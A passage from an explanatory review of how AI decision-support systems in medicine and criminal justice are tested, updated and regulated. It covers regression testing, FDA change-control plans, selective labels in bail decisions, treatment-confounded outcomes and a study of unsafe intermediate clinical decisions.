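for any ε between 0 and Δ. Here ε is an allowance for the difference between the sample and the population, and the second factor is a lower limit on the probability that the difference stays within it. With Δ at 90%, the guarantee is about 73% for 100 known errors and 84% for 1,000. These are worst-case figures, so the corrector may do better.

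Collecting the errors can take a long time. A classifier that is right 91% of the time makes 100 errors in about 1,100 labelled cases, and this calculation applies separately to each possible answer.

A corrector that rejects every answer catches every error. Tyukin and colleagues therefore give a second guarantee, for the share of right answers that the corrector accepts. That share will be low if right and wrong answers have similar scores.

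Suppose a decent corrector, applied to the invented table of 1,000 cases, rejects 70% of the system's 90 errors and 10% of its 910 right answers. It accepts 846 answers, of which 819 are right (96.8%), and sends the remaining 154 cases to the expert. If these are typical of the system's errors and successes, the expert gets about 117 right. Total accuracy is then 93.6%, compared with 91% for the system alone and 87% for the expert alone, and the expert reviews fewer than one case in six.

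### Testing for repaired and newly broken cases

After any of these updates, developers should run the old and new versions on untouched held-out cases and count both the errors fixed and the errors introduced. Suppose the old version is right on 910 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 925. The update might have fixed 15 errors and introduced none, or fixed 60 and introduced 45. Accuracy is the same either way, but the second update is much riskier, because doctors may have learned to trust the system on cases that it now gets wrong. It is also weaker evidence of improvement. Under McNemar's test, a split of 15 to 0 would rarely occur by chance, but a split of 60 to 45 easily could.

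Even if the new version repeats all *n* of the old version's right answers in a test, it could still break other cases. The true rate of breakage could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 cases.

Rare kinds of case need deliberate testing. The 17 questions that collapsed in the clinical-trial study made up 1.4% of the held-out set. A random sample of 100 held-out questions would have missed all 17 about 23% of the time.

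Software developers usually keep a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that every new version must pass. For a medical system, it should include rare diseases, dangerous mistakes and errors that earlier updates fixed. The set is good for catching things that an update has broken, but it can't provide a fair estimate of accuracy because developers choose the cases and see them often.

The stored answers also need updating. Guan and colleagues note that new clinical guidelines can change the correct label for a patient whose details stay the same. A correct update would then fail when tested against an outdated regression set.

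### A small improvement in the AskALCF study

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026), one of the more careful examples of retesting, studied an assistant that answers questions from users of supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A diagnostic program reviews the assistant's answers and assigns a cause to each bad one, such as documentation that was missing or that the search did not find.

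Scientists corrected these diagnoses and explained their reasons. The researchers used the explanations to change the program's rules and instructions, without retraining a model. They had 150 expert-labelled turns, each containing one answer from the assistant. They used 98 to develop the changes and held out the other 52, keeping all turns from a conversation in the same set.

Before testing each change, the researchers named the turns it should fix and the control turns it should leave alone. They accepted three changes and rejected nine. The rejected changes were generally meant to alter the program's conclusion without altering the evidence available to it. This fits the earlier point that a correction can be right even when the system lacks the information to reproduce it.

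On the held-out turns, agreement with the experts rose from 35 to 40 of 52, or from 67% to 77%. The published totals don't show how many individual turns got better or worse across all three changes. At best, five improved and none got worse. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, all five changes would go in the same direction with probability

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

This is the exact two-sided p-value from McNemar's test, and it is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If six turns improved and one got worse, the p-value would be 0.125. The result is encouraging, but 52 turns are too few to be conclusive.

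Across all 150 turns, agreement rose from 108 to 123. This may overstate the improvement, because the researchers had used 98 of those turns to design the changes. About two-thirds of the 150 turns also had a label from only one expert, so some disagreements may be the expert's mistake.

### Measuring noise with repeated runs

Many AI systems give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a retest can show changes that the update didn't cause. In an early test of AskALCF, the model wrote different search queries in two otherwise identical runs, and this changed 16% of the final diagnoses. The researchers had requested a setting meant to make the output repeatable, but the service didn't apply it. They removed this source of variation by saving and reusing the queries.

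They then measured the remaining noise with null edits, which change the wording of an instruction but not its meaning. One run with a null edit changed 9 of 171 diagnoses and another changed 11, but only two diagnoses changed in both. At that rate, about three of the 52 held-out diagnoses would change without any real update, although some of those changes might cancel out.

Jiang and colleagues also tested an instruction meant to stop the assistant from asking unnecessary questions. With Claude Opus 4.8 writing the answers, the assistant asked a question in 145 of 288 cases before the change and 101 afterwards. But when they ran the old version again, it asked a question in only 128 cases, so the fair estimate of the effect is a fall of 27, not 44.

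The new instruction also increased the number of cases in which the assistant failed to ask a necessary question, from 4 to 9 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17 to 24 with GPT-5.6. A retest that counted only unnecessary questions would not have shown this increase. The medical equivalent is an update that reduces false alarms but causes more cases of disease to be missed.

Testing each version two or three times is much better than testing it once. If an update involves retraining, developers should also repeat the training, because randomness in the process can produce models that make different mistakes.

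Retesting is also necessary when the developers have changed nothing. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and changed its answer to 25.5% of the questions. A hospital that rents a model from a company may receive an update it didn't ask for.

### How reuse spoils a test set

Held-out cases gradually lose their value as an independent test if developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose a team tests 20 useless updates on the same 200 cases. Each update changes the result on 10 cases, and each change is equally likely to be a repair or a new error. The average update gains nothing, but the best of the 20 will appear to gain almost six cases, or about 3 percentage points. If the team releases that version, the reported improvement will probably vanish on new cases.

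This can happen even if nobody trains on the test cases, if the team picks the version with the best test score.

Something similar may have happened on a small scale with AskALCF. The researchers say the held-out evaluation turns played no part in choosing changes, but they reverted one revision after "evaluation agreement" fell from 72% to 66%. If that figure came from those turns, they influenced at least one decision. One such decision probably had little effect, but many would make the test much less trustworthy.

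The usual solution is to keep two test sets. Developers can use the first freely to compare versions, while someone outside the team keeps the second and tests only the final candidate on it. That person should replace the second set with new cases from time to time and report how many versions they have tested on it. New cases are expensive when each needs a biopsy or a panel of specialists, so teams will be tempted to reuse old ones.

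### FDA rules on planned updates

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device may need the regulator's permission for a significant update. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker obtain permission for specified future updates in advance. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

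1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The methods for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their effects, including benefits and risks.

The guidance is not legally binding, but the maker must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the version before the current one, the maker can release an update without a new submission if the plan includes the update and the maker follows the authorised methods. If the update fails a performance criterion set in advance, the maker can keep the old version. Releasing the update anyway would probably require a new submission.

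The methods section covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, the 2024 version also expected makers to keep training, tuning and test data separate. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the current version, lists the evidence that each update needs:

- results on a test set kept away from the developers
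- acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- a check that performance hasn't fallen in areas the update wasn't meant to change
- criteria for returning to the previous version

Suppose the maker of retinal software plans to retrain it every year on newly adjudicated photographs, and promises a sensitivity of at least 95%. If the new version detects disease in 97 of 100 affected patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 99%, so the true sensitivity could be below the promised level. If it detects disease in 970 of 1,000, the interval is about 96% to 98%. A good criterion would require the lower end of the interval to be at least 95%, and the maker would need enough verified cases to meet it.

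Users also need to know what has changed. The 2024 text recommends that the labelling describe each update, the device's current performance and the data behind the change. This matters to a doctor who has spent a year learning where the old version tended to fail.

The device rules don't cover all decision-support software. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition of a medical device, and software that analyses medical images fails the first. Retinal software is therefore still a device, but a program that suggests treatments from a written record may not be. A hospital using such a program may have to insist on this evidence itself.

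The FDA's rules for AI devices are still developing. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to finalise its January 2025 draft of broader guidance on managing AI devices during the 2027 fiscal year. It also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which includes the language models behind many newer systems. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, but the paper sets no current requirements, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

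## When the decision affects the outcome used as the answer

A later outcome is usually a better reference answer than an expert's opinion, but the decision under study can hide it or change it. A court that detains someone never learns whether they would have committed a crime if released. A doctor who treats a patient may prevent the illness that a system predicted. In both situations, an accurate record of what happened can still be misleading about how good the system is.

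### Selective labels in court

When labels are selective, scoring a risk tool on the released defendants alone is misleading because judges don't choose whom to release at random.

Suppose a tool gives 100 defendants the same high score, and 60 of them would reoffend if released. The judge hears information the tool doesn't use, such as a threat against a witness, and detains 70 people, including 50 of the 60. Of the 30 released, 10 reoffend. The observed rate is 33%, so a score that correctly implied a 60% risk appears far too high.

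A new tool trained on the released defendants would predict a 33% reoffending rate for this score. If a court relied on that tool without the judge's extra information, it might release everyone with this score, and 60% of them would reoffend. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring what judges privately know leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

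More records of the same kind don't help much. If a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 reoffend, the reoffending rate had all 1,000 been released could be anywhere from 10.5%, if none of the detained would have reoffended, to 40.5%, if all of them would have. A million records with the same proportions would leave the range just as wide.

Researchers can get an exact figure by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two common ones. The first is that, among people with the same recorded details, the decision to release is unrelated to what they would do if released. The second is that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. Under these assumptions, if judges release one in ten people with a certain record, each released person can represent ten people with that record.

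Both assumptions are doubtful in court. The one about recorded details fails when a judge makes good use of information outside the record. The other fails when judges never release people with a certain record, because no released person can then stand in for those detained. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that, for this reason, standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the record contains everything the judge knew.

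### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release more people than others, and some courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues used these two facts in *The Selective Labels Problem* to compare a tool with judges, by a method they call contraction:

1. Find a lenient judge and a stricter judge whose defendants are similar.
2. Take the defendants whom the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known.
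3. Have the tool "detain" the highest-scoring of them until its release rate matches the stricter judge's.
4. Compare how many of the remaining defendants reoffended with how many of the stricter judge's did.

Suppose each judge sees 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900. The stricter judge releases 700, of whom 105 reoffend. The tool removes the 200 people with the highest risk scores from the lenient judge's 900, which also leaves 700. If 84 of these reoffend, the tool does better than the stricter judge while releasing the same number of people. No outcomes have to be guessed, because the lenient judge actually released all 700 people the tool would release.

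*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that contraction has shown algorithms outperforming some judges, but describes it as a heuristic. One weakness is that the lenient judge chose the first 100 people to detain, perhaps using information that the tool lacks. The 84 therefore reflects both the judge's and the tool's decisions, and the tool alone might have released some of those 100 people.

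The comparison also requires the judges to differ only in whom they release. If the stricter judge also orders closer supervision for the people she releases, that could lower their reoffending and make her choices look better than they were. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* makes the idea more rigorous by treating the assigned judge as an "instrumental variable", something that affects who gets released but has no other effect on the outcome. But comparing judges cannot show what would happen if defendants whom all of them detain were released.

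### Randomising whether the judge sees the recommendation

The Dane County trial instead randomised which hearings came with the PSA's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests and judged each decision by what the person would have done if released on a signature bond. A signature bond followed by a new crime is a false negative, and cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime is a false positive.

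The false positives are harder to count than the false negatives, because nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done without it. But randomisation makes it possible to measure how much the false positives changed.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 hearings in each group:

| | Without the recommendation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, reoffended | 120 | 110 |
| Signature bond, did not reoffend | 580 | 570 |
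| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would not reoffend on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a correct signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. Correct signature bonds fell by 10, so unnecessary cash bail must have risen by 10. False negatives fell by 10, so the total number of errors is unchanged. The researchers can work this out without knowing how many of the 300 or the 320 would have reoffended.

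In the trial, the recommendations changed some of the judge's decisions but made no statistically significant difference to false negatives, false positives or total errors. The estimates of these effects were fairly precise.

The method requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if the judge told a defendant they had a high risk score and the news changed their behaviour. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, to make it less likely that a recommendation in one case would influence the judge's decision in another.

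#### What the trial can say about the PSA alone

The PSA never made the decision, so the data give only a range for how well it would have performed alone. Where the judge and the PSA agree, they perform equally. Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the outcome under a signature bond is known. The uncertainty comes from cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, because the outcome under a signature bond was never observed.

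Suppose that in 1,000 hearings the PSA is harsher than the judge 250 times, and 190 of those people do not reoffend. Following the PSA in those hearings would have added 190 errors and removed 60, a net increase of 130. In another 50 hearings, the PSA is more lenient than the judge. Across all the hearings, the PSA would make 180 more errors than the judge if all 50 of these people would have reoffended, and 80 more if none would have. The judge makes fewer errors in either case, and the range is narrow enough to be useful because the PSA is rarely the more lenient of the two.

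Ben-Michael and colleagues found that relying on the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, while the differences in false negatives were generally not significant. They tried weights from 0.01 to 100 for how bad unnecessary cash bail is relative to a signature bond followed by a new crime. The evidence favoured the judge at weights of 1.78 or more and was inconclusive at lower weights.

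The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. We can infer little from this about what a newer model could do with the whole case file.

A search for cases where the PSA's recommendation would help the judge found only those with the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests. Showing the recommendation only in these cases would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

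These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the measure counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have reoffended on a signature bond, even if cash bail did nothing to stop them. Some people pay and go home, so a decision can count as correct without making anyone safer.

### Learning from experts where they agree

When experts always make the same decision about a type of case, the outcome may never appear in the data. For example, a doctor who is confident that a patient doesn't have a disease won't order the test for it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes using the experts' decision as the label in these cases and the observed outcome in all others.

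It is hard to tell where experts agree when only one of them saw each case. The researchers train a model to predict the experts' decisions and look for cases where its prediction is almost certain, say, at least 95%. But that certainty may come from one person's habits rather than from agreement among experts. If a single worker handles most of the night calls to a hotline, for example, the model may learn that worker's rule. The researchers therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and keep only the cases where no single expert has much influence.

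A test of the method used emergency-department records and 20 simulated experts. The aim was to find patients who needed priority care, but the only observed outcome was admission to hospital. Some patients needed priority because of their age or severe pain, even if the hospital didn't admit them. A model trained on admissions alone had an AUC of 0.796. Adding the experts' consistent decisions raised the AUC to 0.860, even when the experts wrongly turned away 72% of the patients in one difficult group. A model trained only on these experts' decisions did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.432.

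The method worked because the experts were inconsistent about the patients they found difficult. They turned away 72% of a group, well below the 95% needed for the method to copy their decision, so the observed outcomes remained the labels for that group.

A bias that every expert applies every time is much more dangerous:

| Simulated bias | AUC using admissions alone | AUC after adding experts' consistent decisions |
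|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

In the last row, the experts agree completely, and the model learns their prejudice as if it were expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that past decisions can't show whether experts agree because they are right.

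They suggest checking how much the method changes the rates at which the system selects men and women. The change was far larger in the last row than in the others, so a large change can serve as a warning. It isn't proof of a problem, because the groups may differ in how much care they need, or the original outcome may have been the biased one.

When a test is cheap and harmless, a better check is to give it to a random sample of the patients whom doctors would never test. If 200 such patients are tested and none has the disease, the rate in that group is probably below about 1.5%. Courts can't easily release a random sample of the defendants whom every judge considers dangerous.

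The method's main application is child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers answer about 15,000 calls a year to a hotline for suspected abuse or neglect, and decide which ones to investigate. A deployed system predicts whether an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. But many children at risk need help but don't need to be removed, and a social worker's visit may reduce the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but the removal label didn't fully capture. Their method significantly improved precision on these cases. This is a good reason to use the workers' knowledge, though the improvement depends on whether the workers were right about which children were at risk.

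### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

In medicine, the outcome is often available, but using the system has changed it. Suppose a hospital system flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so under usual care. Doctors respond to the flags with extra treatment, which prevents 40 of those 60 cases, so only 20 flagged patients deteriorate.

The system's precision, the share of flagged patients who turn out to be positive, appears to have fallen from 60% to 20%, even though the model hasn't changed and its predictions are as good as before. If the treatment had prevented all 60 cases, the apparent precision would have been zero.

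Other measures change too. Suppose the hospital has another 900 patients whom the system doesn't flag, and 20 of them deteriorate:

| Measure | Without the extra treatment | As observed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Sensitivity | 60 of 80 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Specificity | 880 of 920 (96%) | 880 of 960 (92%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 880 of 900 (98%) | 880 of 900 (98%) |

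The last row stays the same because the flags changed nothing for unflagged patients. So a hospital can still use it to look for missed cases, as long as doctors haven't started paying less attention to unflagged patients.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call these treatments "confounding medical interventions". They took a published model based on hospital records and simulated treatment for flagged patients who had not originally received any. As the simulated treatment became more common and more effective, the model's measured AUC fell, although its true performance stayed the same.

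In a further simulation, the system's alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. Observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and observed precision by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or withdraw a system that was preventing a great deal of illness.

### What retraining on those outcomes teaches

If the developers retrain the system on the new records, it will predict a 20% risk for patients like these 100. If the hospital flags only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, the retrained system will stop flagging them, doctors will stop giving them extra treatment, and 60 of the next 100 will deteriorate. Retraining on those results would bring the flags back, and the cycle could start again.

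The pattern is different if doctors respond gradually, giving more treatment to patients with higher predicted risk. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a simple model of this kind of feedback. Without any extra penalty in training, each new prediction is

new prediction = *s* + β × old prediction,

where *s* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the system, and β is the effect of the prediction on the outcome. β is negative when predictions lead people to prevent the outcome.

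In the hospital example, *s* is 60%. A prediction of 60% leads to treatment that lowers the rate by 40 percentage points, so β is −2/3. With repeated retraining, the predictions go from 60% to 20%, 47%, 29% and 41%, and eventually settle at *s* / (1 − β), which is 36%.

At that point the predictions match what happens. The system predicts a 36% risk, doctors treat patients accordingly, and 36% deteriorate. A developer who looked only at accuracy would be pleased, but only 20% of patients deteriorated with the original version, which appeared to overestimate the risk badly.

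If treatment prompted by the predictions lowers every patient's risk by the same proportion, retraining shrinks all the predictions by the same factor, and the system still ranks patients correctly. But some conditions are more treatable than others. Suppose another group has a 45% risk and treatment doesn't help them. Their prediction stays at 45%, which is now above the 36% for the treatable patients, so the system gives priority to the people whom treatment can't help.

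Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to recover β in this model. The prediction moved from 60% to 20% and then to 46.7%. Dividing the second change by the first gives 26.7 / −40, or about −2/3. The developers can use this ratio to calculate the original 60%. This works only if nothing else changes between versions. If the hospital also hired more nurses during that time, the developers would get the wrong answer.

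Retraining becomes even harder when the system's score also determines which outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this combination. For example, a hospital might order a diagnostic test only for patients whose score passes a threshold. If the system scores one kind of patient too low, those patients don't get tested, and the error never appears in the data for the next version.

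### Harmful predictions that come true

Predictions can also cause the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two medical examples. A prediction that a patient will return to hospital may lead to follow-up care that prevents the return. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction looks correct.

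van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examine how such a system can pass an accuracy check while harming patients. In their hypothetical example, a medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. It wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. It then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the people who benefited most.

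Here are some invented figures for 100 patients of each kind:

| | Survive six months, everyone treated | Survive six months, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withdrawing treatment from the patients with the worse prognosis has widened the difference between the groups. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

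In their own numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful use could raise AUC by more than 0.1, and that this didn't require extreme treatment effects. They also worked out what a change in AUC means in different circumstances:

| New policy | Previous policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
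| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high predicted risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high predicted risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example is in the top row. The hospital that began treating flagged patients most closely matches the bottom row, where a fall in AUC is a good sign because treatment has brought high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's.

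The table applies only when the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the previous policy treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it for reviewing a system that a hospital deployed without proper testing, not for monitoring new ones. Still, it shows that a rule such as "withdraw the system if AUC falls" can lead to exactly the wrong decision.

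Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of patients with a predicted risk of 60% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on the old data and remains so once it guides treatment, then either it hasn't changed anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. So if a model helps patients by changing their treatment, its original predictions should no longer be well calibrated.

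Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the FDA's guiding principles on monitoring AI devices seem to focus on predictive performance. An update plan that requires a minimum sensitivity could lead a manufacturer to replace a useful system because its measured sensitivity fell when doctors acted on its predictions.

### Remedies

Hospitals should start by recording who received which treatment, when, and whether the system's output prompted it. Without these records, nobody can tell a failing model from a successful treatment. But the records alone don't show what would have happened without the treatment.

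Leaving treated patients out of the evaluation is a poor solution. In the hospital example, it would remove all 100 flagged patients. If doctors had treated only some of them, those left in the evaluation would probably be the ones who looked least ill, which would bring back the problem of selective labels.

Adding treatment to the model as another input can also cause errors. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk for people whom treatment has made safer. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can further widen the gap between predictions and outcomes.

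#### Randomised withholding

The most direct solution is to hide the system's output for a random sample of patients and see what happens to them. If the hospital withholds the flag for 100 patients and 60 deteriorate, it can estimate the true precision at 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%.

As a result, 40 of those patients deteriorate when treatment would have prevented it. That is hard to justify once a hospital knows the system helps. Withholding flags is much easier to defend when a system is new and nobody knows whether it works, or when staff can't act on every flag anyway. The Dane County trial was more defensible because nobody had shown that the recommendations were an improvement, and the judge still decided every case.

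If the main question is whether patients benefit, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the system to some caregivers and not others, then compares the outcomes of all their patients. If patients were randomised instead, a doctor who sees flags for some patients might start to treat similar patients differently even when the flag is hidden. The trial can't show whether a benefit comes from the model or the treatment, but a hospital may not need to know that to decide whether to keep the system.

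Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces the system is cheaper but much less reliable. Deaths may fall because winter has ended or because the hospital has started using a better drug. They may also stay the same because doctors ignore an accurate system.

#### Causal models

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the system. For precision, their correction is

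true precision = observed precision − (effect of the system on the outcome rate / share of patients flagged).

In the hospital example, the system led doctors to treat 100 more patients out of 1,000, and these patients' risk fell by an average of 40 percentage points. The system therefore lowered the overall rate of deterioration by 4 percentage points. The hospital flagged 10% of patients, so the corrected precision is 20% − (−4% / 10%), which is 60%.

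In their simulations, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and precision closely matched the true values. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered the risk by 30 points instead of 40, it would calculate a precision of 50% and wrongly conclude that the model had deteriorated.

A randomised trial of the treatment can provide that estimate if its patients resemble the hospital's. Without one, researchers have to compare treated and untreated patients and adjust for everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They can't test whether they have missed something, because a doctor may have acted on information that nobody recorded. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction for each patient, and it assumes that the system influences doctors only through its alerts.

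Developers can also design the model from the start to predict each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model could have shown that patients with fast-growing tumours had the most to lose. It is harder to build than an ordinary prediction model, because building it requires either a large, detailed trial or records that contain everything relevant to the doctors' choices. But its predictions are closer to what the doctor needs to know, because the patients with the worst prognosis aren't always the ones treatment will help most.

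## What a correct final answer leaves unmeasured

Most of the tests described so far score one answer per case. But clinicians make many decisions about a hospital patient before they settle on a diagnosis, and an early mistake can do harm even if the final diagnosis is right. For example, a system that recommends sending a patient home on the first day, then correctly identifies a heart attack on the third, would get full marks on a test that scores only the final diagnosis.

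*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its method, ClinTraj, rates every decision a system makes during a case, a sequence the paper calls a trajectory.

### Replaying cases in stages

The 300 cases came from three sources:

- 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a teaching hospital in China
- 96 emergency admissions to the cardiology service of an American hospital, from a research database called MIMIC-IV
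- 108 teaching cases from several specialties, from a public benchmark called ASCENT

The researchers divided each case into checkpoints. For hospital patients, the first checkpoint was admission, and each later day with new results added another. At each checkpoint, the system received its own earlier decisions and only those results that doctors could have had by then, without the doctors' assessments or plans. It had to give a working diagnosis, list the tests and treatments the patient needed, and decide whether the patient could go home.

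The scoring had four steps:

1. A language model rated every decision for clinical validity and, separately, for potential harm.
2. The researchers drew a sample of 300 trajectories, containing 1,372 decisions. They deliberately included more of those that the model had flagged.
3. Three people with clinical backgrounds, from a pool of ten, rated each decision in the sample independently. The median became the reference answer.
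4. If the three differed widely or disputed a critical action, a senior physician decided. This applied to 23% of the decisions.

The harm scale runs from 0 to 3. Moderate harm (2) means a credible risk of harm such as delayed treatment or avoidable deterioration, and severe harm (3) means a credible risk of death, permanent disability or irreversible injury. Each decision gets the rating of its most dangerous part, which may be something the system failed to recommend. A decision rated 2 or above counts as potentially unsafe.

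Because the sample contained too many flagged trajectories, the researchers weighted the results to match the full set.

### Unsafe decisions behind correct diagnoses

The table covers only trajectories that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis.

| Source | At least one potentially unsafe decision | 95% confidence interval | At least one clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 43% to 67% | 24.8% |
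| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 60% to 88% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 26% to 55% | 24.3% |

The three sources aren't directly comparable because seven systems were tested on the Chinese cases and only four on the others, partly because the rules for MIMIC-IV don't allow its records to be shared with models run by outside companies. For the three models that Chen and colleagues used to compare the sources, the figure for the Chinese hospital was 63.6%.

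Cases with more decisions also give a system more chances to make an unsafe one. If a system has a 10% chance of making an unsafe decision at each of four checkpoints, and the chances are independent, 34% of its trajectories will contain at least one. The ASCENT cases averaged 2.7 checkpoints, compared with 5.8 for MIMIC-IV, which may explain some of the difference. But length doesn't explain the whole problem, because 40.5% of the trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis in the Chinese cases contained an unsafe decision within the first two checkpoints.

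OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those trajectories included a potentially unsafe decision. That leaves about 59% of cases with an acceptable diagnosis and no potentially unsafe decision. These figures are estimates because the researchers combined ratings across systems and did not rate enough GPT-5.6 Sol trajectories to judge it alone.

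Google's Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its successful trajectories were more likely to include an unsafe decision.

The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out something urgent, which accounted for 42% of the failures the physicians identified, compared with 15% for settling on a diagnosis too early. Omissions are easy to miss in an ordinary review because there is no bad recommendation to object to.

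### Why complete records hide the problem

A labelled case usually contains the whole record, including results that arrived after the early decisions. To test the effect of this, Chen and colleagues gave five models the complete set of results at every checkpoint, but still asked what to do at that point in the patient's stay.

Final diagnoses were acceptable 77.8% of the time when the models had the complete record and 77.4% when they received it in stages, but the share of trajectories with an unacceptable decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%. In about half of the intermediate decisions, the models explicitly relied on results that didn't yet exist.

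When the models had the complete record, their early decisions looked better if scored against the final diagnosis. Their working diagnosis included it in 90.9% of intermediate decisions, up from 87.4%. But the share of decisions that were defensible at the time fell from 69.7% to 41.9%.

All the figures in this comparison come from the language model that did the first round of rating. It rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians. The difference between the two conditions is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, because the same model rated both conditions.

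### Correcting a system during a case

The corrections discussed earlier were for training a system. A doctor can also correct a system partway through a case and let it continue, which changes its later recommendations without changing the model.

To test this, Chen and colleagues found the first error in a trajectory, kept everything up to that point the same, and ran the next two checkpoints four times. In one run the system got no feedback, and in another it was told only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. The other two runs supplied a full correction, which explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it, once in a structured format and once in prose.

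Physicians rated the results for 150 errors, 50 from each source, without knowing which feedback the system had received:

| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting a decision without explanation fixed barely more errors than the roughly one quarter that the system corrected anyway as new results came in. Many hospitals could meet a requirement for "human oversight" with a reject button, and this is good evidence that they shouldn't. The format of the correction made little difference, and the prose version resolved 72.6% of errors.

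The new problems, which had to be unrelated to the original error, are harder to interpret. The gap between a structured correction and a bare rejection was 10.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 19 points, so the true increase could be small or large. Only 39.6% of structured corrections led to a safe recovery, in which the error was gone, the next decision was at least defensible and no new unsafe problem followed.

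Still, correcting the system worked much better than just rejecting its decision. At the next checkpoint, 56% of the corrected trajectories had resolved the error, were defensible and contained no unsafe elements, compared with 15% after a rejection.

#### Possible causes of the new problems

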